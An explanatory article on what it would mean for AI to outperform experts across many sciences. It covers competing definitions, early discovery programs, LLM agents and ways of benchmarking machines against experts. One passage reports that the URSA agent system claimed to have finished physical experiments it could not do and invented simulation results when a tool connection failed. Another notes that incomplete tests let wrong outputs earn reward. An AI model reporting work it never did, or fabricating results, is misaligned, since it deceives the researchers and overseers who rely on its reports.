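# Superhuman AI across the sciences: what it would mean for AI to outperform experts in many fields at once

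## What the idea is and where it comes from

Superhuman AI across the sciences is the prospect that artificial intelligence (AI) will do scientific work better than human experts in many fields at once. A field is a scientific discipline with its own training, methods and standards of evidence, such as organic chemistry or number theory. A system is superhuman in a field if it exceeds the expert baseline on the tasks that make up the field. This baseline is the measured performance of named human experts on the same tasks, under stated conditions of time, tools and pay. Breadth is the number of fields in which one system or set of systems exceeds the expert baseline.

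People easily confuse this claim with a weaker one and a stronger one. The weaker claim, that a machine can beat experts at a single task, has been true for decades. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) gives arithmetic and chess as examples, which is why he thinks a definition of superintelligence needs the words "many domains". The best-known example in science is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

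An AI that succeeds at one task will not automatically succeed at the rest of research. In *Nobel Turing Challenge*, the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano (2021) compared science with the board game Go, at which AlphaGo had beaten the best human players. Go has a finite number of possible positions, about 10^170, and coordinates describe each one exactly. In science, the number of possible hypotheses may be infinite, the published record contains errors and even fabrications, and testing a hypothesis often takes an experiment. Winning at Go did not require overcoming these difficulties, which Kitano expects engineers to make manageable.

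The claim that AI could outperform experts across the sciences is weaker than the claim that it could do every human job. A system could outperform every chemist and geologist and still be useless as a nurse or a roofer. Ross King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, gives two reasons why science may suit AI better than many other kinds of work. A scientific problem has a fairly narrow context, so a system can work on it without knowing about vegetables or politics. Nature also does not try to deceive the investigator, as a competitor in business or an enemy in war might. These reasons seem sound for analysis but are weaker for laboratory work, and King thinks human scientists remain ahead in physical grounding, tacit knowledge of experiments and recognising which questions are important.

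### Four definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the broadest definition. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted by the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, defines superintelligence as an intellect that performs far better than humans "in virtually all domains of interest". An earlier version of the definition, in his *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), covers "practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills". Science is therefore only one part of the definition, and a machine that outdid every scientist but had no social skills would not meet it.

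In the 1998 paper, Bostrom leaves open how such an intellect would be built. It could be a single computer or a network of them. But he did not count the scientific community as a superintelligence. It can do things that no individual can, but it is not an intellect, and it does much worse than one human brain at many tasks, such as real-time conversation. By the same reasoning, a loose collection of excellent programs, one for each science, might not qualify either, even if together they outperformed the experts in every field.

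Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a model that is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. The model could use a computer in every way a remote worker can. It could work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed. It would have no body, but it could control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies could run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although how fast the physical world responds may limit them.

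Amodei repeated this definition almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The essay also contains a thought experiment about a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, and a forecast that powerful AI could be one to two years away, though Amodei adds that it could take considerably longer. His dates call for some caution because he runs a company that sells such systems. The definition includes neither the population figure nor the forecast, so it can be used without relying on his dates.

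In *Artificial intelligence to win the Nobel Prize and beyond*, Kitano (2016) challenged engineers to build an AI system that would make a Nobel-worthy discovery in the biomedical sciences. By 2021 he had named the project the Nobel Turing Challenge and extended its goal beyond biomedicine. He now wanted AI scientists to "make major scientific discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050". The system must work with a high degree of autonomy and produce discoveries at scale. It must also make strategic choices about what to study, and explain the value, methods and reasoning of its discoveries to others. The prize is a symbol of the level he has in mind, and he adds that the challenge does not imply that machines will make all major discoveries.

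The most recent of the four comes from Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. His October 2026 paper, *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), starts from the premise that machines are better, faster and cheaper than people at scientific work that can be done through a computer. His abstract applies this to "most" such work and his introduction to "nearly every" such task. The difference matters because the work left over could be the hardest. DeBardeleben explicitly sets aside whether and when the premise will come true, and asks what would limit science if it did.

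| | Breadth | Autonomy | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Virtually all domains, science among them | No condition | No condition |
| Powerful AI | Most relevant fields | Works alone for up to weeks on tasks that someone assigns | No body, but can control laboratory equipment |
| Nobel Turing Challenge | No minimum number of fields | Chooses its own research topics | Needs highly automated laboratories |
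| Premise of DeBardeleben | Most or nearly all computer-based scientific work | No condition | Outside the premise |

King's 0-to-5 scale of scientific autonomy helps with the third column. At level 0, the AI is an ordinary tool. At level 3, it selects and runs experiments and updates its model, but people have set the question and the range of permitted experiments. At level 4, it runs a research programme within a broad domain, and at level 5, it identifies important problems and invents new methods without human intervention. Kitano's challenge requires something close to level 5. An AI could meet Amodei's definition of powerful AI at level 4 or lower, since a person may still set its tasks. King separates autonomy from quality, since a level 3 system can make an important discovery and a level 5 system can produce trivial or incorrect work.

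A system can thus satisfy one definition and fail another. A robotic laboratory that chose its own topics and produced a stream of Nobel-quality discoveries, all in immunology, would meet Kitano's challenge while covering only one field. A set of programs that did the reading, coding and data analysis for every science on request, but never operated an instrument, would meet DeBardeleben's premise and fail Kitano's challenge. Claims that superhuman AI for science has arrived, or never will, are therefore ambiguous without a stated definition.

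### The steps of scientific work

All four definitions treat scientific work as a unit, and it helps to take it apart. DeBardeleben gives a simple sketch with eight steps:

1. Reading the literature and combining the existing evidence.
2. Forming hypotheses and candidate explanations.
3. Designing experiments, observations and simulations.
4. Developing the software, models and experimental procedures.
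5. Running the simulations and the physical experiments.
6. Analysing the results and comparing rival explanations.
7. Validating the conclusions, which includes working out how uncertain they are and which claims the evidence supports.
8. Communicating the finding, so that others can scrutinise it, reproduce it and build on it.

These steps form a cycle called the research loop. Scientists rarely go through them once and in order. A failed experiment may expose a flaw in the design and send them back to step 3. A surprising result may call for a new hypothesis or another look at the literature.

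In mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science, all eight steps can be done on a computer. In a laboratory or field science, step 5 requires physical work, such as moving samples. DeBardeleben points out that the people who run an experiment also judge whether the instrument is behaving normally, whether the specimen is representative and whether an odd reading deserves attention. That judgment is hard to separate from the manual work, so a robot that performs the movements has not necessarily taken over the step.

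The list contains no step for choosing the question. DeBardeleben treats that choice separately, as a problem of selection, and Kitano makes it one of the two conditions of success. Amodei stresses that he means the full cycle. He imagines a "virtual biologist" who analyses data, designs and directs experiments, and invents new ways of measuring. He complains that people commonly think of AI in biology as only a tool for analysing data, which would be step 6 alone.

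### Early discovery programs

Researchers have been trying to automate parts of this loop for about sixty years. DENDRAL, which began at Stanford University in the mid-1960s, was designed to help analytical chemists identify molecules. A mass spectrometer breaks a molecule into charged fragments and measures them, and a chemist must work out which arrangement of atoms could have produced that pattern. DENDRAL searched the possible structures, using explicit rules drawn from chemists' knowledge to narrow the search. King calls it the world's first expert system and says it performed at expert level in its specialised domain. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, learned rules for interpreting spectra from examples. Neither program could pose its own problems or run experiments, and the chemical rules were useless in other fields.

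BACON, a program by Patrick Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Żytkow and Herbert Simon, used a few rules of thumb to search for equations that fit numerical data. If two quantities rose together, it computed their ratio, and if one rose while the other fell, it computed their product. If some combination stayed constant, it reported that as a law.

This method can find even Kepler's third law of planetary motion. Let *D* be a planet's distance from the Sun and *P* the time it takes to orbit. *D* and *P* rise together, so the program tries *D*/*P*. That ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies the two to get *D*²/*P*. This rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies these two to get *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 11.86 years to orbit, so its value is 140.6/140.7, very nearly the Earth's value of 1.

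The idea behind such programs is that discovery is a search through a space of possibilities. *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* concludes that if creativity is such a search, a computer that searches should be able to show it. BACON only partly supports this. It recovered laws that scientists already knew, using data in which people had already picked out the relevant quantities, and for planetary motion, obtaining such data was much of the difficulty. King values BACON mainly because it showed that a machine could carry out one part of discovery as a series of explicit operations.

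Both programs depended on data that people supplied. In 1990 Żytkow and colleagues connected an AI system directly to laboratory equipment, which King regards as the first such case. King and his colleagues later built the robot scientist Adam, described in papers of 2004 and 2009, to find the unidentified genes that code for known yeast enzymes. Adam stored background knowledge and competing hypotheses as logical statements. It selected experiments that could distinguish between the hypotheses, carried them out with laboratory robots, interpreted the data and revised the probability of each hypothesis, then used the results to choose further experiments. According to King, Adam was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way.

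Its successor Eve, the subject of a 2015 paper, did early-stage drug discovery. Eve screened chemical compounds, learned from the results which ones looked promising and chose the next tests accordingly. Kitano mentions that Eve identified TP-470, originally intended as a cancer drug, as a candidate against malaria. Explanation mattered less in Eve's work than in Adam's. Eve searched efficiently for compounds that scored well on tests that people had set up in advance. King sees it as the ancestor of today's "self-driving laboratories", which choose, run and analyse experiments within a fixed domain.

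King and Kitano differ on whether to call these robots autonomous. King, who has a stake in the matter, calls Adam autonomous. Kitano calls both systems highly automated but not autonomous, because people had designed the problem and the process in detail. They hardly disagree on the facts. King lists Adam's narrow, highly structured domain as its main limitation, and a system of that kind fits level 3 on his own scale. Kitano reserves the word "autonomous" for systems that also choose the problem.

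### Language models, agents, benchmarks and rewards

To extend a system like Adam to a new field, researchers had to encode that field's knowledge by hand. Large language models (LLMs) have removed much of this obstacle. An LLM is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. After further training, it can answer questions, summarise papers, write software and translate between ordinary language and formal notation. It is a general model, meaning that people use the same one for chemistry, history and tax law, whereas AlphaFold is a specialised model for one kind of scientific task. King warns that LLMs produce false statements, invented references and plausible hypotheses with no experimental support.

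An agent is a model that plans and carries out many steps with tools such as search, code or laboratory equipment. To find out whether a gene affects a disease, an agent might search for papers, download a data set, write an analysis program, fix the program if it fails, and summarise the result. An AI scientist, in King's sense, goes further by covering the whole research loop with a specified degree of autonomy. The company Sakana AI named one of its systems "The AI Scientist", but King classes it as an agentic system, one level of ambition lower. The system goes from an idea to a draft paper, but its experiments are all in machine learning and run entirely in software.

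Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as several hundred exam questions in chemistry. If experts have attempted the same tasks, researchers can also compare the systems with people. A high score is evidence of ability on those tasks and perhaps on similar ones. DeBardeleben notes that performance on literature search is weak evidence of performance on estimating uncertainty, so each part of the scientific workflow needs its own evaluation.

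Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. The model attempts a problem, something scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Scoring is easiest when a computer can check whether an answer is right without a human judge. A set of tests can check a program, and a proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof. A proof assistant is software that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules.

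Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a proof and the proof assistant accepts two. The accepted attempts receive a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each reward, so the two successes count as +0.75 and the six failures as −0.25. Training then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the successes and less likely to reason as it did in the failures. Developers can repeat this over a vast number of problems without needing a mathematician to check the attempts.

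The method's results depend on the quality of the check. If the tests for a program are incomplete, a wrong program can pass them and earn the full reward, and training then reinforces the mistake. There is no such quick check for whether a compound slows a disease, because researchers have to test it in cells, animals and patients.

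## Ways in which a machine could exceed experts in many fields

In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguishes three ways an intellect could surpass a human one. It could think faster, consist of many minds working together, or think better. According to the online chapter summary *Superintelligence 5*, he calls these speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

Speed helps with reading, reasoning and calculating. At 50 times human speed, which is within Amodei's range, data analysis that takes a person a year would take about a week. But a cell culture that takes three weeks to grow would still take three weeks, equivalent to a wait of almost three years for a human researcher.

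Running many copies of an AI model helps when a task splits into parts that can be done at the same time. In his essay *Superintelligence is already here, today*, the economist Noah Smith quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who suggests taking 1,000 open problems and trying 20 known techniques on each. A mathematician making one attempt a day would need about 55 years to make all 20,000 attempts, but 20,000 copies of an AI model could finish in the time it takes to make one. Extra copies would help much less with a long proof in which every step depends on the previous one.

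Quality is harder to illustrate, because a quality superintelligence could do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice. The closest human parallel may be a rare insight that no amount of routine work could replace. One of Smith's readers, Marian Kechlibar, cites Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Gerhard Frey noticed that a counterexample would produce a strange elliptic curve, an object from a different part of mathematics. Andrew Wiles later proved the theorem by showing that such a curve could not exist. A machine would have an advantage in quality if it routinely noticed such connections, including some that no mathematician would ever see.

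*Superintelligence 5* argues that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well, because it does not have to divide up the task or spend time communicating. A group may still benefit from its members' different knowledge and approaches, but this benefit is probably smaller for copies of one AI model, which have all had the same training.

### A collection of specialised models

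The most direct way to cover many fields is to build a separate model for each important task. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Finding a single structure in the laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, explains that the problem suited AI because there were far too many possible shapes to search by conventional computing, researchers could measure success exactly, and decades of experiments had supplied examples to learn from.

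Pushmeet Kohli leads the science programme at Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold. He says the first version, in 2018, was the best available but not accurate enough to be useful. The redesigned AlphaFold 2 reached atomic-level accuracy in 2020, and its database now contains predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

DeepMind's GNoME does similar work for materials. It learned from about 48,000 known stable materials to predict which other arrangements of atoms would be stable. The laws of quantum chemistry determine this, but calculating it directly takes a lot of computing time, so GNoME approximates the answer. It proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 of them were stable enough to be promising. Kohli equates this with 800 years of scientific progress, which seems too generous for a list of predictions. As he acknowledges, researchers still have to make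 and test the best candidates.

AI weather models follow the same pattern. They predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state, and repeating this step extends the forecast.

A specialised model can be cheap to train. In The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, the Oxford physicist Héloïse Stevance says that training her supernova detector took only 15,000 examples and her laptop. Obtaining the examples often costs more than the training. AlphaFold depended on data from decades of laboratory work, and many fields have no comparable dataset. Covering all of science with specialised models would mean gathering data and expertise separately for each task.

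These models are also useless outside their tasks. King points out that people normally choose the problem, the form of the inputs and outputs, the training data and the measure of success. AlphaFold cannot determine which proteins are worth studying, and what it has learned about proteins cannot be used to improve a weather forecast.

### One general model

A user can ask a general model a question in ordinary language, with or without papers, data or images, and get back text, calculations or computer code. A chemist who wants help with statistics can use the same model. But training a leading model requires terabytes of data and a server farm, which The Economist says only a few of the world's richest companies can afford.

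General models do badly at some tasks that specialised models do well. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B to write out the coordinates of 334 proteins. They scored the results from 0 to 100 for similarity to the true shape. A score of about 50 usually means the overall fold is right. Qwen averaged 4.55. It is a fairly small model, but four other general-purpose systems also scored below 17.

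A general model acting as an agent can get around this weakness by running specialised programs. It might call AlphaFold to predict a protein's structure, then use the result to suggest an experiment. However, it must be able to detect when a program's output is unreliable.

In *Building an AI Polymath* (2026), the astrophysicist Shirley Ho proposes a different kind of general model. She argues that scientific literature and computer code are not enough to learn from. Her "polymathic" model would also learn directly from measurements by telescopes, temperature sensors, medical scanners and other instruments. The main obstacle is that scientific data come in incompatible formats, and interpreting them often depends on details of the instrument and its calibration. Ho wants to build a shared Science Data Bank that preserves these details.

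### Many copies organised as a research group

Developers can also give several copies of a general model different jobs. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, suggest four roles:

1. A generation agent proposes a model or an explanation.
2. A critic agent looks for inconsistencies and signs that the proposal merely fits accidental features of the data.
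3. A verification agent tests its predictions against data.
4. A controller agent coordinates the others.

Suppose a star dims from time to time. The generation agent might propose that a planet is passing in front of it. The critic could object that the dips are irregular, and the verification agent could calculate the dips a planet would cause and compare them with the observations. If the two did not match, the controller would request another explanation.

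Jimenez and colleagues present a system called Denario as a prototype of this approach, although its modules follow the stages of writing a paper: idea, literature, methods, analysis, paper and review. The user describes the data and available tools, and Denario can return anything from an idea to a complete draft. In *The Denario project* (2025), Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues used it to write papers in about ten fields, from astrophysics to neuroscience, and asked experts to assess them.

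One of the team's tests of Denario used 91 simulations of salt water between sheets of graphene (carbon one atom thick) with various chemical groups attached. Members of the team had already published an analysis of the data. The team gave Denario ten prompts, ranging from a broad question to several pages of instructions. Two runs failed completely. On a scale from 0 to 3, the other eight averaged 3.00 for understanding the context, 2.25 for choosing methods, 1.37 for scientific insight and 1.00 for novel insight.

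Denario often missed the main published finding, that the type of chemical group largely determines how the water moves, while the number of groups strengthens the effect. It did well with a very detailed prompt, but people had already done much of the scientific thinking by specifying the files, methods and graphs in the prompt and computing the basic results in advance. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues see Denario as a research assistant that can explore many possibilities superficially while scientists pursue the best ones in depth.

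Los Alamos National Laboratory has built a more flexible system. *URSA* (Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2025) describes separate agents for planning, web research, forming hypotheses and executing tasks, which users can combine as needed. The hypothesis agent stages a debate between a proposer, a critic and a competitor. The execution agent writes and runs code and can operate physics simulators.

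In one test, URSA designed a capsule for inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers compress a tiny fuel pellet until atomic nuclei fuse. The researchers supplied a description of the capsule's five layers, a published paper on similar designs and access to the Helios simulator. URSA had to choose the layer thicknesses that would produce the most neutrons. It found a near-optimal design in fewer than ten simulations. Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to earlier results and uses it to choose the next simulation, needed 47 in its best run.

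This saving could matter a great deal, because detailed fusion simulations can take days on a supercomputer. But URSA had information from the relevant literature that the standard method lacked. The researchers repeated the test only a few times and used a simplified, one-dimensional simulation. They also compared URSA with an algorithm, so the result does not show that URSA can outperform fusion experts.

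A search for alloys with useful properties at low temperatures went much worse. URSA's planning agent included steps for making and testing metal samples, which the system could not do. The execution agent then reported that it had completed them. Repeated instructions that URSA could not perform physical experiments did not stop this. In another case, the connection to Helios was faulty, and URSA invented a set of results and a best design.

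A critic agent may not catch such inventions if it relies on the same language model and sees only the text the other agents produced. Grosskopf and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a record of actions that does not depend on the language model. Denario and URSA ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so newer versions may make these mistakes less often. A group of agents also costs more to run than a single query, because every round of proposal and criticism calls the model again. Experts must still spend time checking the result.

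### Does training in one science improve others?

If learning one science made a model better at others, a general model could benefit from every field at once. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, thinks general models will beat specialised ones. He cites the "bitter lesson", a phrase coined by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, who observed that AI systems in areas from chess to speech recognition improved once researchers stopped dictating how they should approach the task. According to The Economist, OpenAI is betting that a general model will outdo a specialised one even at the task the latter was built for.

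The bitter lesson gives this bet only limited support. It is an argument against building human methods into a system, but a system can avoid those methods and still have only one task, like a chess program that learns entirely by playing against itself. Chen needs separate evidence that a model benefits from learning many tasks.

Liu and colleagues looked for such evidence by turning known protein structures into questions with exact answers, such as whether the 23rd and 147th amino acids in a chain are in contact. They trained Qwen on 12 questions about each of 1,000 proteins, and added a second training signal based on the proteins' coordinates. They tested it on ten benchmarks unrelated to protein structure, covering spatial puzzles, networks, science questions and general reasoning. Its average accuracy rose from 45.09% to 48.33%, and it improved on all ten.

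To test whether real proteins mattered, the researchers trained the same model on answers computed from random points in space. This raised the average by only 0.92 percentage points. Training it to copy answers, or to learn mismatched ones, made almost no difference. The model thus seems to have learned something from real protein structures beyond the format of the answers.

But the benefit was mainly on spatial and network problems. On the four science benchmarks, the average gain was about 1.7 points with real proteins and about 1.5 with random points. This is very weak evidence that learning about proteins helps with other sciences, and The Economist goes too far in saying that such learning appears to make models better at everything else.

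The effect also varied between models. Three sizes of Qwen and another model, InternVL, improved, but Google's Gemma hardly changed. Liu and colleagues say that the trained models may have learned to reason better, to use their existing abilities more reliably, or simply to handle the answer format, but their experiments do not show which.

Ho suggests a test for transfer between any two fields. Researchers would train one model on field A and then field B, and train another on field B alone with the same amount of computing. If the first did better on field B, learning field A helped. In early tests in fluid dynamics, training on biological fluids or ocean simulations improved a model's performance in areas such as aerodynamics and astrophysics. But the same basic equations govern many kinds of fluid, so this is less surprising than a transfer from proteins to unrelated sciences would be.

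DeepMind's record supports the case for specialised models. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. The company has since released Co-Scientist, a system based on many instances of its general Gemini model, which Kohli describes as an expansion of its work rather than a change of direction. A general model that matched AlphaFold without calling on a specialised program would be decisive evidence for Chen's side. The Qwen model fell far short of this, as its score for predicting protein shapes rose from 4.55 to only 16.88 after training on protein structures.

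### What breadth adds

A system with expert knowledge of many fields could make discoveries that require more than one of them. In the standard example, from 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist who did not practice medicine, connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow in response to cold.

Swanson started with the literature on Raynaud's. As *EpiphaNet* explains, a few papers reported that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. He then looked for research on these properties that did not mention Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil made blood thinner and red blood cells more flexible. This suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, although no publication had directly connected the two.

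One group of papers may connect A with B, and another B with C, when nobody has connected A with C. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* quotes Swanson's description of such literatures as "complementary but disjoint". Connecting A with C produces a hypothesis, which still needs a test. A small double-blind trial published in 1989 partly supported Swanson's hypothesis about fish oil and Raynaud's. Fish oil delayed attacks in people with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without another underlying disease, but did not help people whose Raynaud's accompanied another disease.

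Swanson compared paper titles himself. Computers can search far more widely, but they also find many more useless connections. When *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked possible connections to Raynaud's by the number of concepts they shared with it, fish oil came 1,025th. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used a different method and a program that filtered out unhelpful linking concepts. Further filtering by type of concept raised fish oil from 141st to 80th under one ranking rule and from 128th to 45th under another. Even then, a researcher who did not already know the answer would have had to consider dozens of other candidates.

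The number of possible combinations of fields grows much faster than the number of fields. If science has 200 fields, there are 19,900 possible pairs (200 × 199 / 2). Two hundred specialists could cover every field without any of them knowing two, and a person who mastered two fields would cover only one pair. A system with expert knowledge of all 200 could examine every pair.

Most pairs of fields will yield nothing useful. Some have no relevant concept in common, or share only one as general as temperature. Neighbouring fields have more in common, but their researchers are more likely to have found the best connections already. A chain of reasoning can also fail even when each step is true. If thick blood were a result of Raynaud's and played no part in causing the attacks, thinning it would not prevent them. If a machine proposed just ten hypotheses for each pair of fields, scientists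 would have 199,000 to evaluate.

A simpler benefit of breadth is recognizing the same concept in different fields. A theoretical physicist who commented on Smith's essay asks a language model whether a concept exists in other disciplines, and gets a list of the names each discipline uses. This could spare scientists from reinventing methods that other fields already have, and they can check the answer by looking up the names.

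### The argument that superintelligence already exists

Smith thinks breadth combined with machine speed already amounts to superintelligence. Computers have long exceeded people in memory and calculation, but they handled language and concepts poorly. Language models now handle both at roughly human level. In his view, such a system can read an entire scientific literature in minutes, be an expert in every complex subject at once and work without a break. No human can do this, so he considers the system superintelligent even if its judgment never becomes much better than a thoughtful person's.

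The usual objection is that AI is "jagged", meaning that a system may solve a very hard problem and then make an absurd mistake on an easier one. Smith answers that human intelligence is jagged too. He says that chimpanzees have better working memory than people and that his rabbit is better at telling sounds apart, but that nobody takes this as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

A superintelligence need not be better than people at everything, just as a mathematician doesn't need good hearing to write a valid proof. But a single weakness matters more in scientific research, where one bad step can ruin the rest. If a system invents an experiment, for example, every conclusion that depends on it is invalid. Suppose that a system gets seven of the eight steps in the research loop right 99% of the time, but the remaining step only half the time. If the errors are independent, it gets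 through the whole loop correctly only about 47% of the time (0.99⁷ × 0.5).

Speed can compensate for this if correct results can be recognised reliably. With a 47% success rate, four independent attempts would have about a 92% chance of producing at least one correct result. In mathematics, a proof assistant can often identify the correct result, while in a laboratory science this may require four experiments. This difference helps to explain why many of Smith's strongest examples come from mathematics. The Economist reports that OpenAI has since published solutions to more than 300 open mathematical questions in a single day.

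Smith's claim that AI is an expert in every subject also needs more support than he gives it. Most of his examples show AI helping researchers, and he acknowledges that it was not yet clear whether AI was greatly accelerating science. He is right that today's systems read and calculate faster than any human, but showing that they are superhuman in many fields would require comparing their work with that of experts in each one.

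## How a machine's work is compared with that of experts

A comparison across many fields needs a list of fields, a set of tasks in each and two scores. For a field *f*, let *M*(*f*) be the machine's average score on the tasks and *H*(*f*) the expert baseline on the same tasks. The margin, *d*(*f*) = *M*(*f*) − *H*(*f*), is positive where the machine did better. The claim that a machine outperforms experts in many fields can then mean at least three things:

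1. It is better on average, so the mean of all the margins is above zero.
2. It is better in a stated share of the fields, such as 80%.
3. It is better in every field, so even the smallest margin is above zero.

Here is an invented example with five fields and scores out of 100:

| Field | Machine | Experts | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90 | 50 | +40 |
| Chemistry | 80 | 60 | +20 |
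| Genetics | 75 | 60 | +15 |
| Geology | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| Ecology | 40 | 65 | −25 |

The machine's mean margin is +8 points, so it passes the first rule. It leads in three of the five fields, which is enough to pass the second rule if the required share is half, but not if it is 80%. It fails the third rule because it trails the ecologists by 25 points.

The average can mislead because a large lead in one field makes up for failures elsewhere. Without mathematics, the mean margin in the example would be zero. The result also depends on how the testers divide up science. If they split mathematics into number theory and geometry, each with a margin of +40, the mean would rise to about +13 and the share of fields to 67%, although the machine would be no better. Under the third rule, dividing fields more finely can make the test harder but never easier, because a field's average may hide a weak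 subfield.

Many definitions of advanced AI use the second rule without giving the share. Amodei's "most relevant fields" could mean 51% or 95%. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) propose "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper. They likewise require a given level of performance on "most" tasks. They leave the exact share open but expect it to be very high, though below 100% because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

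A small lead may also be luck. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) counts a lead only if it is large compared with its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary with a different sample of tasks. The standard error is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Suppose the standard deviation in genetics is 60 points. With 25 tasks, the standard error is 60/5 = 12, so the lead of 15 points is only 1.25 standard errors, below the suggested threshold of 2. With 100 tasks, the same lead would be 2.5 standard errors and would count. This formula does not account for luck in the choice of experts.

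*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) gives a strict version of the third rule. A system's score in each family of tests, such as reasoning or memory, is its worst result in that family, and it must reach a threshold in every family. A high average could then not hide a weakness, but an excellent system could fail because of one badly made test.

*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents in the life sciences, combines scores on three levels of research work by taking their geometric mean (the cube root of their product). One low score reduces this more than it would reduce an ordinary average. For example, scores of 90, 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 63 but a geometric mean of 43.

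### Which human?

The verdict also depends on which experts set the baseline. Morris and colleagues define five levels of performance on a task:

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than 100% of people |

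On the scale proposed by Morris and colleagues, "skilled" means having the relevant skill, so a test of written English would compare the system only with people fluent in English. A machine that narrowly beats the median chemist is superhuman relative to that baseline, but only "Competent" on this scale. Morris and colleagues put AlphaFold at the top level, but only for its one task.

Measuring the higher levels requires many experts. The best of nine randomly chosen experts will, on average, be at about the 90th percentile of all experts. To have a 95% chance of including at least one expert from the top 1%, researchers would need to recruit about 300. Showing that a machine is better than everyone is harder still because, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

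Some proposals compare machines with educated adults rather than experts. Burnell and colleagues suggest a representative sample of adults who have completed at least secondary school, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult". These baselines are reasonable for measuring general intelligence but too low for a claim about science. If fewer than one in a hundred of these adults know any organic chemistry, a system could outscore 99% of them in that subject and still do worse than every chemist.

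Even careful summaries can confuse the average expert with the best one. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, says in one passage that the best models outperform "the best human chemists" on ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions. In two other passages, it says only that they outperform chemists on average.

A team of experts can be much harder to outperform than any one of its members. Suppose five experts are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. All five will be wrong about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), so at least one will be right about 99% of the time. But the team will score 99% only if it can recognise the right answer whenever a member gives it. If it settles yes-or-no questions by majority vote, it will be right only about 68% of the time.

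Experts' errors are not independent in practice, because some questions are hard for everyone. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition that the research organisation Epoch AI ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2025. About 40 people, a mixture of subject experts and exceptional undergraduates, formed eight teams and attempted 23 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. The average team solved 19%. If their successes had been independent, the teams would have solved about 81% of the problems between them (1 − 0.81⁸). They actually solved about 35%.

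OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22% of the problems, more than the average team but less than the eight teams combined. But it had one attempt at each problem, while the combined teams had up to eight. Extra attempts help machines too. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5 solved 29% of a larger set of FrontierMath problems on its first attempt, and 46% at least once in 32 attempts. Anyone comparing a machine with people should state how many attempts each side had, and who or what picked the best answer.

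### Little time and the wrong specialists

The MIT teams had four and a half hours, or less than 12 minutes per problem if they worked on one at a time. Participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. The teams would probably have solved more with several days.

Some experts also had to work outside their specialism. Epoch AI chose advanced problems from topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, and none of the eight teams had an expert in all four. This matters more in broader tests, because one general model can attempt every question while each expert knows only a small part of the material. A low human average may then reflect a poor match between people and questions. Giving one person questions from every field is reasonable if developers want to show that a machine has more breadth than any individual,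 but to show that it is superhuman in number theory, they must compare it with number theorists.

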